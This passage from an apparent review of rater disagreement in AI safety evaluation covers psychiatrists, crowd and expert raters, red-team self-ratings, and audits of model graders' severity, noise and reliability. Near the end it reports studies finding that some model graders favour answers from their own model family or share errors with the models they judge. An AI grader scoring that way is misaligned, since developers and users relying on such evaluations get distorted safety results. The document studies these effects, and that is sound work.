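According to one passage in the paper, C found the answers both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other raters did. That passage takes a high harm score to mean more harm, but in the printed rubric a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so by that rubric C rated the answers the least harmful of the three raters. C could have used the scale backwards, but then C would have judged nearly every answer close to lethal, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that the passage has the scale backwards. A reversed scale can look like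 an extreme opinion, so anyone comparing raters should rule out this mistake first.

### What the interviews add

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that were safe but not very useful. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C put weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

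C's approach explains the scores on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and told the interviewer that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. A required only that the chatbot suggest professional help and not present its answer as therapy. The researchers call this a disagreement about values that no amount of further training would resolve.

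That conclusion goes too far, because the rubric supports both readings. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending a professional. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description, so A could give it a 4 and C a 2. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the statement and one about the recommendation, would probably remove much of the gap in scores. A and C might still disagree about whether chatbots *should* have to give the reminder, but the team would then know what each had seen in the answer.

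For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which the researchers take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But alpha can also be negative simply because some raters score consistently higher than others. Suppose three raters give every answer a 4, a 4 and a 2, respectively. Two scores for the same answer always come from different raters, while two scores drawn from all the answers sometimes come from the same rater and match. Disagreement within answers is therefore greater than chance would predict, and alpha is −0.5, even though no two raters ranked any answers in opposite orders.

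When A gave an answer a 4, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so we can learn almost nothing about C's score from A's. Correcting C's scores by adding 1.69 points would make the two averages equal, but nearly every answer would then have a score of 3.69, and C's scores would still lack A's distinctions between answers.

### What three raters can and cannot show

The study disproves the common assumption that experts with similar training, a shared rubric and a practice session will score alike. One well-documented counterexample is enough to disprove it, and the researchers call their result an existence proof.

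The study can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, or that the approaches caused the differences in scores. Only one psychiatrist took each approach, and another safety-first psychiatrist might not have scored like A. The three also differed in specialty and experience (4, 13 and 8 years), and all trained in the United States.

No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so the study can't distinguish stable opinions from inconsistency. The eight factors also provide less evidence than eight independent measures would. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists mostly formed one impression of risk and used it for both scores. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, but C's correlated at only 0.05, partly because C's boundary scores hardly varied.

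The interviews are informative, but they came after the scoring, and the researchers used them to look for explanations of patterns they had already found. People are good at supplying reasons for what they have done. C's stated rule can be tested, however. If C followed it, the 28 answers that didn't get a 2 should mostly be the ones with an explicit reminder. Anyone can check this, because the researchers have released the answers and the scores.

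B also remarked that the same answer might help one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine who is reading it. Some apparent differences in philosophy may come from raters picturing different people. A team could test this by adding two sentences about the user to each item and checking whether the scores move closer together.

### Do a rater's higher scores mean greater harm?

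Interviews take too long for a team of hundreds. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* offers a statistical alternative. It treats each score as the product of two steps: the rater perceives some level of severity, then picks a number to express it. Two people can perceive the same severity and pick different numbers. Since nobody can observe perceived severity directly, the paper uses two measures, both running from 0 to 1, to test whether the items a rater scores higher are more often harmful according to a yes-or-no reference.

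Weighted recall area equals the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen harmful item strictly higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so ties add nothing to it.

Monotonic precision area measures whether the share of harmful items rises with each step up the scale. The analyst calculates this share at each score. Then, for every pair of scores, the analyst takes the share at the higher score and subtracts the largest share at or below the lower score. The measure is the sum of these differences divided by the largest possible sum, with a negative sum counted as zero.

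In an invented example, Ana and Ben score the same 20 answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 2. The reference marks ten of the answers as harmful.

| Score | Ana: harmless | Ana: harmful | Ana: share harmful | Ben: harmless | Ben: harmful | Ben: share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 64% | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 67% |

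Ana gave seven of the ten harmful answers a 1, which is higher than the 0 she gave 60% of the harmless answers. She gave the other three a 2, which is higher than any score she gave a harmless answer. Her weighted recall area is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. Ben's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8, also 0.72. By this measure, they are equally good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

The other measure, monotonic precision area, separates Ana from Ben. The share of answers that are harmful rises by 0.64 from Ana's 0s to her 1s, by 1.00 from her 0s to her 2s and by 0.36 from her 1s to her 2s. These differences total 2.00, the maximum for a three-point scale, so her area is 1. Ben's differences are 0.89, 0.56 and −0.33, which total 1.11 and give an area of 0.56. A score above 0 from Ben is a good warning of harm, but his 2s are less reliable than his 1s. A team that sends only 2s to a senior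 reviewer would miss five of the nine harmful answers that Ben had marked 1 or 2.

Neither measure changes if a rater adds a point to every score, provided the scale has room for the higher scores, so both help distinguish sensitivity from harshness. A team that uses a fixed cutoff still has to check harshness separately. A rater like C, who gives nearly everything the same score, does badly on weighted recall area because of the ties.

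### The reference decides who looks unresponsive

The researchers applied both measures to groups of raters in two public datasets. In the first, people recruited for their varied backgrounds scored AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4. Trained raters labelled the same images as safe or unsafe using written guidelines. The groups were based on combinations of ethnicity, age and gender.

The same people's scores looked normal or deficient depending on which reference they were compared with. When the reference was the trained raters' labels, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but they told unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did. When the researchers instead used the scores of the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters came out lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the guidelines covered harms to historically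 marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment did.

The results also varied with the type of harm. On sexual images, monotonic precision area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for White raters. On images showing bias, Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive of any ethnic group. Calling any group poor raters would therefore make little sense, and the researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

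The second dataset contained 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The rest of the crowd served as the reference. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because they knew the slang.

However, all these results pool individuals. In the image dataset, a group's score for an image is the most common score among its members, so a group can look responsive while some of its members score almost at random. Most of the disagreement is between members of the same group, who agreed with one another hardly more than with outsiders. For the main ethnic, age and gender groups, the agreement coefficient ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within groups and from 0.23 to 0.25 between groups.

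Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *PluriHarms*, using a different method. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower ones. A team that adjusted raters' scores by demographics would still get most individuals wrong.

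### Red-teamers, crowd raters and preference labels

In red-teaming, the person who scores an attack is often the person who carried it out. In the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, attackers rated their own success, so a high average could mean that an attacker was skilled or that they rated generously. As some check on this, three reviewers re-rated 1,000 transcripts. On the yes-or-no version of the question, agreement among the reviewers (kappa) was 0.55, and it fell to 0.49 when the attacker's own rating was included. The attackers seem to have judged a little differently from the reviewers, though the reviewers didn't agree very well among themselves.

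About 50 of the roughly 300 attackers in that study made some 80% of the attacks, so the pooled success rate also depended heavily on them. If those 50 overrated their own success, the pooled rate would be too high even if the other 250 rated theirs accurately.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to publish individual safety ratings. For this Google dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Every rating carries a rater number. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104.

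A company safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and only 4% the reverse. The crowd was more lenient even though a single yes to any of the safety questions was enough for an "unsafe" label. Some of those questions concerned company policy more than danger, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand, and ordinary people may not have minded. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, bad task design and poor items.

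Their quality filter shows how hard it is to tell careless raters from strict ones, since a filter based on repetition alone would treat them alike. A person who gives every conversation the same label may not be reading, but psychiatrist C gave 92% of answers the same score on boundaries and had a clear reason for it.

More recent red-teaming studies tend to report agreement for the whole group. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) reported a good overall Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 for seventeen annotators' harm ratings, but agreement was notably lower for answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5. They attributed this to the model's many refusals rather than real disagreement, which is plausible because alpha drops when almost all the scores are 1s. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* later found more variable harm ratings for GPT-5 as well as for Claude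 Sonnet models. Neither group-wide figure shows whether one or two annotators caused the variation. Van Doren and Ford's statistical model included a term for each annotator, but they don't report the individual estimates, which would have shown this.

Rater-level data on preference choices are scarcer still, although these choices directly shape how models behave. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets outsiders can analyse usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and often the time. They don't reliably identify the rater, and they rarely record workload, breaks or what the rater had seen earlier that day. The OpenAI summary ratings are a useful exception because they identify raters, but they are scores for summaries, not safety preferences.

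Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a temporary cause of disagreement. They suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to favour comforting answers. They have no data on whether this happens, but they calculate what would follow if it did. If a fifth of labels came from raters in that state, and the state raised the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference would shift by 3 points. Adding more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the shift, and it would add less precision than expected. If labels within groups of 200 workers had a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels would be worth only about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured the real correlation among preference raters. Keeping rater IDs and timestamps would let a team check whether a person's choices drift during a work shift.

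### Telling the explanations apart

Anchor items are the best test for error against a fixed rule. The team picks answers that the policy clearly settles, records their correct scores and mixes the answers in with ordinary work. If Ben misses these, he has misread the rule or isn't paying attention. If he ranks them correctly but always scores them one point too low, he is using the scale differently. If he scores them correctly but disagrees with Ana on answers that the policy doesn't settle, he probably has a different view. The anchors need checking too. When a rater does badly on both responsiveness measures, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* recommends inspecting the reference labels along with the rater's scores, since either could be wrong.

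For questions with no official answer, the team can use anchoring vignettes, a survey method that Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004 to compare people who understand a response scale differently. Respondents rate their own situation, then rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale. In one comparison, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed when the researchers used the vignettes to adjust for how each group used the scale.

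For safety raters, the vignettes would be short cases of mild, moderate and severe harm. In this invented example, three raters score the vignettes and then a real answer, on a scale where 5 is the most harmful.

| Rater | Mild case | Moderate case | Severe case | Real answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carl | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ana and Ben gave the real answer different scores, but they agree about the harm because both put it level with the moderate case. Carl gave it the same score as Ben but put it level with the severe case. An agreement statistic calculated from the scores would count Ben and Carl as the matching pair.

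The method assumes that raters use the scale the same way for vignettes and real answers, and that everyone sees the same level of harm in each vignette. The second assumption is doubtful here. If Ben thinks all drug advice is dangerous, he will score a drug vignette high, and the adjustment will erase a real difference of opinion. Vignettes should therefore come from topics on which the team already agrees. They should also cover the middle of the scale. Li and colleagues gave their raters a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about child trafficking as an example of 100, and told them to place everything else according to their own values. Raters disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range upwards.

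Repeat ratings, as in a noise audit, show whether Ben is erratic. But steady scores don't prove that he has a considered view, because he will also repeat a misreading. A rater who gives almost every answer the same score will look consistent too. If C had rescored every answer on boundaries, giving 2s at the same rate but at random, at least 85% of the scores would still have matched.

Interviews can then explain a stable difference, especially if the team tests the rater's explanation. C's rule was that a chatbot must state that it's an AI and not a professional. The team could add that statement to copies of 20 answers and mix the copies into later work. C's scores for the copies should rise sharply, while A's should hardly change. If C's scores stayed at 2, C's explanation would be incomplete.

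Some disagreements arise because a rater doesn't know enough to judge the response. Wan and colleagues found during their own labelling that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues similarly doubted whether their crowdworkers could judge instructions for making a bomb. An "I don't know" option and a specialist reviewer would help more in these cases than adjusting scores.

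### When correction is justified

Once the team knows why two raters differ, whether it should remove the difference depends on what it asked them to do. In 2022 Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply written guidelines and set their own opinions aside, from descriptive labelling, in which the organiser wants those opinions. In a prescriptive project, a departure from the guidelines is an error and the team should correct it. In a descriptive project, it makes sense to correct for how raters use the scale but leave their opinions unchanged.

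The 34% disagreement between the crowd and the experts in DICES could reflect error or a different view, depending on what the task was. If it was to apply Google's safety policy, the experts who oversee its guidelines are a reasonable authority, and the crowd missed many violations. But if it was to find out what people consider unsafe, the experts' ratings are just a few more opinions, with no special authority.

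Many projects never make this choice. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Without a definition, nobody can say that a rater is wrong. Suppose a model answers a request for weapon instructions with steps that wouldn't work. One rater counts the answer as harmful because the model complied, and another counts it as harmless because nobody could use it. Wan and colleagues' own guideline counts compliance as enough for weapons and hacking, but requires plausible harm for fake news. Another team might decide differently, but a written rule gives raters a way to settle what looks like a clash of values.

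The case for a single standard rests mostly on fairness and practicality. A user's answer shouldn't depend on which rater scored similar answers during training, just as a criminal sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. A chatbot also has to respond in some way when a person mentions suicide, and if the company doesn't choose a standard for that response, whichever raters are on the panel at the time will set it. Publishing the standard at least lets outsiders criticise it.

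The case for preserving disagreement is that the standard may be wrong, or may suit some users better than others. The psychiatrist study points out that strict rules on boundaries could keep people from relying too much on a chatbot but could also put off those with no other support. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither of them would defend. More training might bring the scores together, but the researchers worry that after long discussions the scores would measure conformity instead of independent judgment. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The image ratings raise a similar concern, because a team that "corrected" raters towards the crowd would have changed Black raters' scores the most.

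I think the case for a single standard is stronger when scores are used to decide what a model may do, and the case for preserving disagreement is stronger when a team is still working out the standard. A team can do both if it keeps every individual score, enforcing a rule now and using the recorded disagreements to debate it later. But if it gives raters a rubric, as the psychiatrist study did, it shouldn't treat every departure from the rubric as a legitimate difference in philosophy. Some departures may be misreadings, which the team can check by first fixing the ambiguous wording.

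That study suggests asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that each score is labelled with the view behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. Such weighting is harder for a general chatbot, because its developers don't know who will write to it next.

They also suggest sending answers to a human reviewer when experts disagree widely. This is sensible, but the team has to remove constant differences between raters first. If two raters always give a 4 for boundaries and a third always gives a 2, every answer shows the same wide disagreement, and the reviewer gets all 360. After the team subtracts each rater's average from their scores, disagreement remains only on answers where someone departed from their usual score, and those are worth reviewing.

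## What audits of model graders have found

Model graders are easier to audit than psychiatrists because a model can score thousands of items, as many times as the organiser will pay for. Every grader can score every item, so there is no need to link raters through shared cases. In the most complete audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored student essays. The results may not carry over to safety labels, since a grader that is harsh about grammar may be lenient about drug advice. But the studies of hate speech and safety are less complete, so the essay audit gives the best comparison of the different kinds of noise.

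Sunkavalli used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from four writing tasks. The ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000 and are the sum of five skill scores, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Two trained people had scored each English essay. Every grader scored every essay three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the data. The model calls cost about $460 in total.

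### Equal correlations, very different severity

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. This 219-point gap averages 44 points for each of the five skills, which is more than a full step of the scale. Yet the correlations between the 12 graders and the reference all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama's was 0.50 and Sonnet's was 0.53, so a team choosing by correlation would have had no reason to expect the two to differ in severity.

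The reference scores are weak. They came from websites that mark practice essays, with no record of who gave which score, so nobody can be sure that Sonnet is 189 points too harsh. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the reference scores, because comparing one grader with another cancels them out.

The English essays provide a better human reference because two trained raters scored them. Those raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range in every task, while the 11 model graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the task. Comparing the extremes of 11 graders with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

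A model's severity also varied with the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but on the English tasks it scored below the trained raters by 4% to 28% of the score range. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the graders in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means identical orders), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). A newer version of a model could also differ in severity. A severity estimate therefore applies to one version of a grader, with one rubric, on one kind of text.

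The graders also seemed to compress the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the lowest reference scores include some whose scores are too low by chance, and any second rater will look generous on those. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the graders with the other trained rater, whose errors are independent of the sorting. The compression remained in two of the four tasks, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

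### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Because the graders scored everything three times, the audit can separate all three kinds of noise. This is the variance table for the Portuguese essays, with Sunkavalli's separate entries for essays and their topics combined:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Kind of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between essays | 14,552 | 60.1% | None |
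| Differences between graders' averages | 4,048 | 16.7% | Level |
| Graders' reactions to particular essays and topics | 3,716 | 15.4% | Pattern |
| Same grader, same essay, another call | 1,877 | 7.8% | Occasion |

Taking the square roots gives standard deviations of 64 points for level noise, 61 for pattern noise and 43 for occasion noise, and 98 points for all three combined. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two graders picked at random would differ by about 110 points on average on the same essay.

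Level noise makes up 42% of the graders' total noise, so adjusting every grader's average would remove the largest part of the noise but leave more than half of it. In the 1981 audit of federal judges, level noise made up 38% of the total.

Occasion noise depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli ran the graders at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, each grader lost at least 38% of its occasion noise, and one lost all of it. Average severity changed by no more than 9 points, so setting the temperature to 0 makes scores steadier but leaves them about as harsh or lenient as before.

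### Grader rankings and halo

Sunkavalli expected such large differences in severity to distort the ranking of graders by weighted kappa, the usual way to choose a grader. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each grader's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half and compared the rankings before and after. The hypothesis failed because, although sixteen pairs of graders changed places, the largest change was 0.029 in kappa, and meaningless corrections could produce changes of up to 0.107 by chance.

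However, the graders' kappas only ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so a change had to cover about half that range to be detected. Severity probably doesn't badly disrupt the choice of grader, but it can still do harm when the chosen grader's scores are compared with a fixed cutoff.

The halo result is less clear. Each grader scored all five skills in one call. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and checked whether the leftover errors on different skills were correlated. The average correlation was 0.26 for the graders and 0.15 for trained people scoring English essays. The difference narrowly exceeded the 0.10 margin that Sunkavalli had set in advance as a sign of excess halo.

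But this compared models on one exam with people on another. When Sunkavalli had the graders score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed. The graders' median correlation was 0.19 on one task, where the two people had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the people had 0.53 and 0.59. The human correlations also depended on whose scores were included in the statistical model. The same people's scores gave correlations of 0.26 or less when it was fitted to people alone, and 0.36 or more when it included the graders.

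Sunkavalli leaves the question open and admits that the second check might never have happened if the first result had been the opposite. A team can still compare halo between graders it has fitted together, but it can't use a halo figure from another study as a benchmark.

### Hate speech on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had a much better reference for the nine models they anchored to a human scale. They used 70 online comments, each with ratings from more than 200 people. The ten questions about each comment range from its general sentiment to whether it calls for mass killing.

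All nine models were more inclined than the median person to choose the more hateful answer. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people. GPT-OSS 120B, from the same company, was 0.58 logits further away, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4. Across a larger set of 33, more capable models tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index).

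Each model's overall figure hides opposite errors on different questions. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their other answers would predict, but they were mostly stricter about calling a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. About 88% of both people and models called one comment about violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of people also said it called for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models (11%). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious questions literally and use "hate speech" for almost any negative remark near the name of a group.

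Question order also had an effect. When the researchers reversed the list so that genocide came first, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag. GPT-OSS changed the most, and its odds of moving up to the next answer fell by almost half. These four models were also the least capable on the general index.

Most models' severity varied with the group a comment targeted. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, and the less capable ones flagged them more readily. A single severity correction for each model would leave all of these differences in place.

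### Close agreement on a broken scale

The models agreed well about violence even though its five response options did not work as an ordered scale. To see how both can be true, take an invented question with three options: "no", "partly" and "yes". Its threshold is 1 logit for moving from "no" to "partly", and −1 logit for moving from "partly" to "yes". The second threshold should be the higher one, so the options are out of order. By the Rasch formula, a grader of severity 0 answers as follows:

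| Position of the comment | No | Partly | Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

"Partly" is never the most likely answer, even for a comment exactly in the middle. But if most comments are clearly violent or clearly not, graders will nearly always choose the same end of the scale for any given comment, so agreement will be high. The agreement coefficient then mainly measures whether graders can sort comments into two groups. It can't show that "partly" means less violence than "yes". An average near "partly" will usually come from graders who chose opposite ends.

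The people who built the human scale had already reduced the questions on violence and genocide to two options, because human raters didn't use all five in order either.

Model graders can also agree closely with each other on questions where they agree least with people, so checking only agreement between graders can miss the problem. On the "hate speech" question, Krippendorff's alpha among the nine models was 0.86, the second highest of the ten questions, but the models' average kappa with the median human answer was 0.70, the lowest of the ten.

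### Advice and crises

The closest study to everyday safety grading is by Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*. They ran 20 scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching with three chatbots, collecting 3,000 messages. Three models from the same companies then graded every message from 0 to 5 on six measures, using identical instructions. A message counts as a failure if its score falls below a fixed cutoff. The table gives the share of applicable messages that each grader failed:

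| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice safety | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Boundary safety | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 17.8% |
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% | 22.4% |

The graders' failure rates for advice differed widely from their 7% average. Claude's rate was more than twice the average, GPT's was a little over half of it, and Gemini's was about a fifth. If a developer set a limit of 5%, the chatbots would pass with either GPT or Gemini as the grader, but fail with Claude or on the average of all three. GPT was much more lenient than Claude about advice but stricter about boundaries (whether the chatbot encourages dependence).

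Keeman and Keeman conclude that Gemini misses failures, and there is some evidence for this on crisis handling. A psychologist scored 173 of the messages, and Gemini's crisis scores were 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's on average, though that average covers only about 11 messages. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the chatbot replied warmly but didn't call for help. Gemini gave this reply the top score for crisis handling.

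On advice, by contrast, all three graders were harsher than the psychologist, Claude by 1.04 points and Gemini by 0.04, so the most lenient grader was the closest. The psychologist attributed this to having a medical background and a habit of treating advice as safe until it specifies a dose. Keeman and Keeman therefore sided with the stricter graders on advice and with the psychologist on empathy. That may be sensible for a screening tool, but it means the data didn't show which grader was right. They also used these choices to train and release their own grader, so they have an interest in showing that the others are inadequate.

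The graders agreed much better on whether a crisis was present at all, with an alpha of 0.80 and disagreement on only 6.8% of messages. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of the 173 messages, while the graders flagged between 14 and 25. Keeman and Keeman stress that false alarms are the safer kind of error. But each grader also missed two or three of the psychologist's 12, which is a lot for a system meant to detect crises, though 12 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate.

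Alpha for consistency of tone was 0.81, the highest of the six graded measures, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.28. The paper attributes the high alpha to everyone giving 4s and 5s. Bunched scores normally lower alpha, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and tone shouldn't count as a measure on which the graders agree.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian government study, found a similar contrast between advice and obvious danger. Six graders judged whether chatbot answers were safe. Alpha was 0.60 in English for questions about violence, crime and similar harms. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, even though the graders gave matching labels 74% of the time.

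Most of the graders rated nearly all the advice safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Its ratings resemble those of the psychiatrist who gave almost every answer a 2 because it lacked a disclaimer. One grader applied a rule that the others didn't, and the instructions didn't specify whether the rule was correct. A majority vote would have rated the answers safe every time, without anyone deciding whether the objection was valid.

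Individual graders were sometimes inconsistent too. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one answer safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation. It flagged the Hindi version's lack of warnings, but the English version had none either.

### Do graders favour their own family?

Keeman and Keeman conclude that, of the three graders they compared, only Gemini favours its own model family. They report that Gemini scored messages from Google's chatbot 0.99 points higher than the other two graders did, while GPT and Claude scored their own companies' messages about 0.12 points lower than the other graders did.

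That comparison mixes favouritism with general leniency. Gemini's scores averaged 4.56 over all the messages, while the other two graders' averaged 3.86. Each company's chatbot wrote a third of the messages, so the published averages imply that Gemini scored the other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other two graders did. Only about 0.43 of the extra points it gave Google's messages are specific to Google.

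Claude also favours its own family once the same calculation is applied. It scored its own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other graders did, but scored everyone else's about 0.89 points lower. The difference of 0.77 points is a larger effect than Gemini's. GPT still shows no favouritism.

Even this doesn't prove that Claude is biased. All three graders scored Google's messages below the average score they each gave, so those messages may have been weaker, and a strict grader may mark down weak messages more than a lenient one does, whoever wrote them. Distinguishing bias from strictness would require messages of equal quality from each company, or a different kind of comparison.

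*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses such a comparison. Its graders chose between pairs of answers, which cancels out general leniency. After correcting for measurement error, the study found that graders from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family. It links much of this preference to likelihood, the probability the grading model assigns to an answer's wording.

Favouritism can also come from shared errors rather than a preference for a family's style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers to judge whether other models had answered correctly, so a grader that made the same mistake as the model it was judging marked the mistake as correct. Every grader in the study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and some considerably overstated the accuracy of models from the same company.

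### Graders that matched people

One audit found that most models were close to a human examiner in severity. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten models and two certified examiners scored 120 pieces of writing by 30 American students of Chinese. For overall scores, one examiner had a severity of −0.20 logits and the other −0.81. Eight of the ten models differed less from the first examiner than the second examiner did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at −0.30 and DeepSeek R1 at −0.18. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1, at 0.50, and Gemini 2.0, at 1.25.

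The first examiner had given the models scored examples and advice on applying the rubric. That could explain why they scored close to this examiner, and why they varied less than Sunkavalli's graders, which had only a rubric. But when everyone scored separate traits, such as language use, both examiners were more lenient than all ten models. The models are now old, and in the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), Jiao and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to rank the models.

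*Judging the Judges*, a paper presented in April 2026, found that one model was as severe overall as a human expert when grading English essays, but more lenient about the development of ideas and harsher about language conventions. These two errors cancelled out in the total, just as two raters' errors can in a stacked table. The model would give the right total to a student with good ideas and poor spelling only by chance.

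Sunkavalli's results also include near-matches. On one English task, Qwen3's scores differed from the trained raters' scores by no more than about 1% of the score range, but on another they were lower by 32% of the range. A grader's agreement with people on one task is therefore a poor guide to its agreement on another.

The choice of people also affects the result. In the news-summary study by Cong and colleagues, the correlation between people's and graders' quality estimates rose from 0.37 to 0.69 when only the three expert raters and the seven larger models were compared. Crowd workers and very small models had evidently caused much of the disagreement. The experts and the larger models still had trouble with different summaries, since the correlation between the two groups' leftover errors was only 0.09.

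### Why more calls and more graders leave errors in place

A grader's error on one call can be written as a sum:

error = shared bias + shared error on the item + level + pattern + occasion

The first two terms are the same for every grader on the panel. Calling one grader repeatedly and averaging the results shrinks only the last term. In Sunkavalli's table, a single score has noise of 98 points. Averaging three calls cuts the occasion variance to a third and the total noise to 92 points. No number of calls can bring the total below 88. Nine of the 12 graders were consistent enough on a single call by the study's standard, and the other three needed two calls. On the English essays, even the best grader's three-call average had a larger error than a second trained rater in three of the four tasks.

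Adding different graders also reduces level and pattern noise, but not the errors that graders share. All 11 graders were harsher than the trained raters on all four English tasks, so averaging all 11 would still leave the scores too low by about 19% of the range. The variance table doesn't show this bias because it only compares graders with one another. If human scores are available, measuring the bias against them and subtracting it can help.

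A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra votes. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. At the correlation of about 0.95 that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found between repeated calls to Qwen3, five calls are worth 1.04 independent votes. In the study's test of choosing the better of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Models from another company, MiniMax, had lower correlations of about 0.7, which makes five calls worth 1.3 votes.

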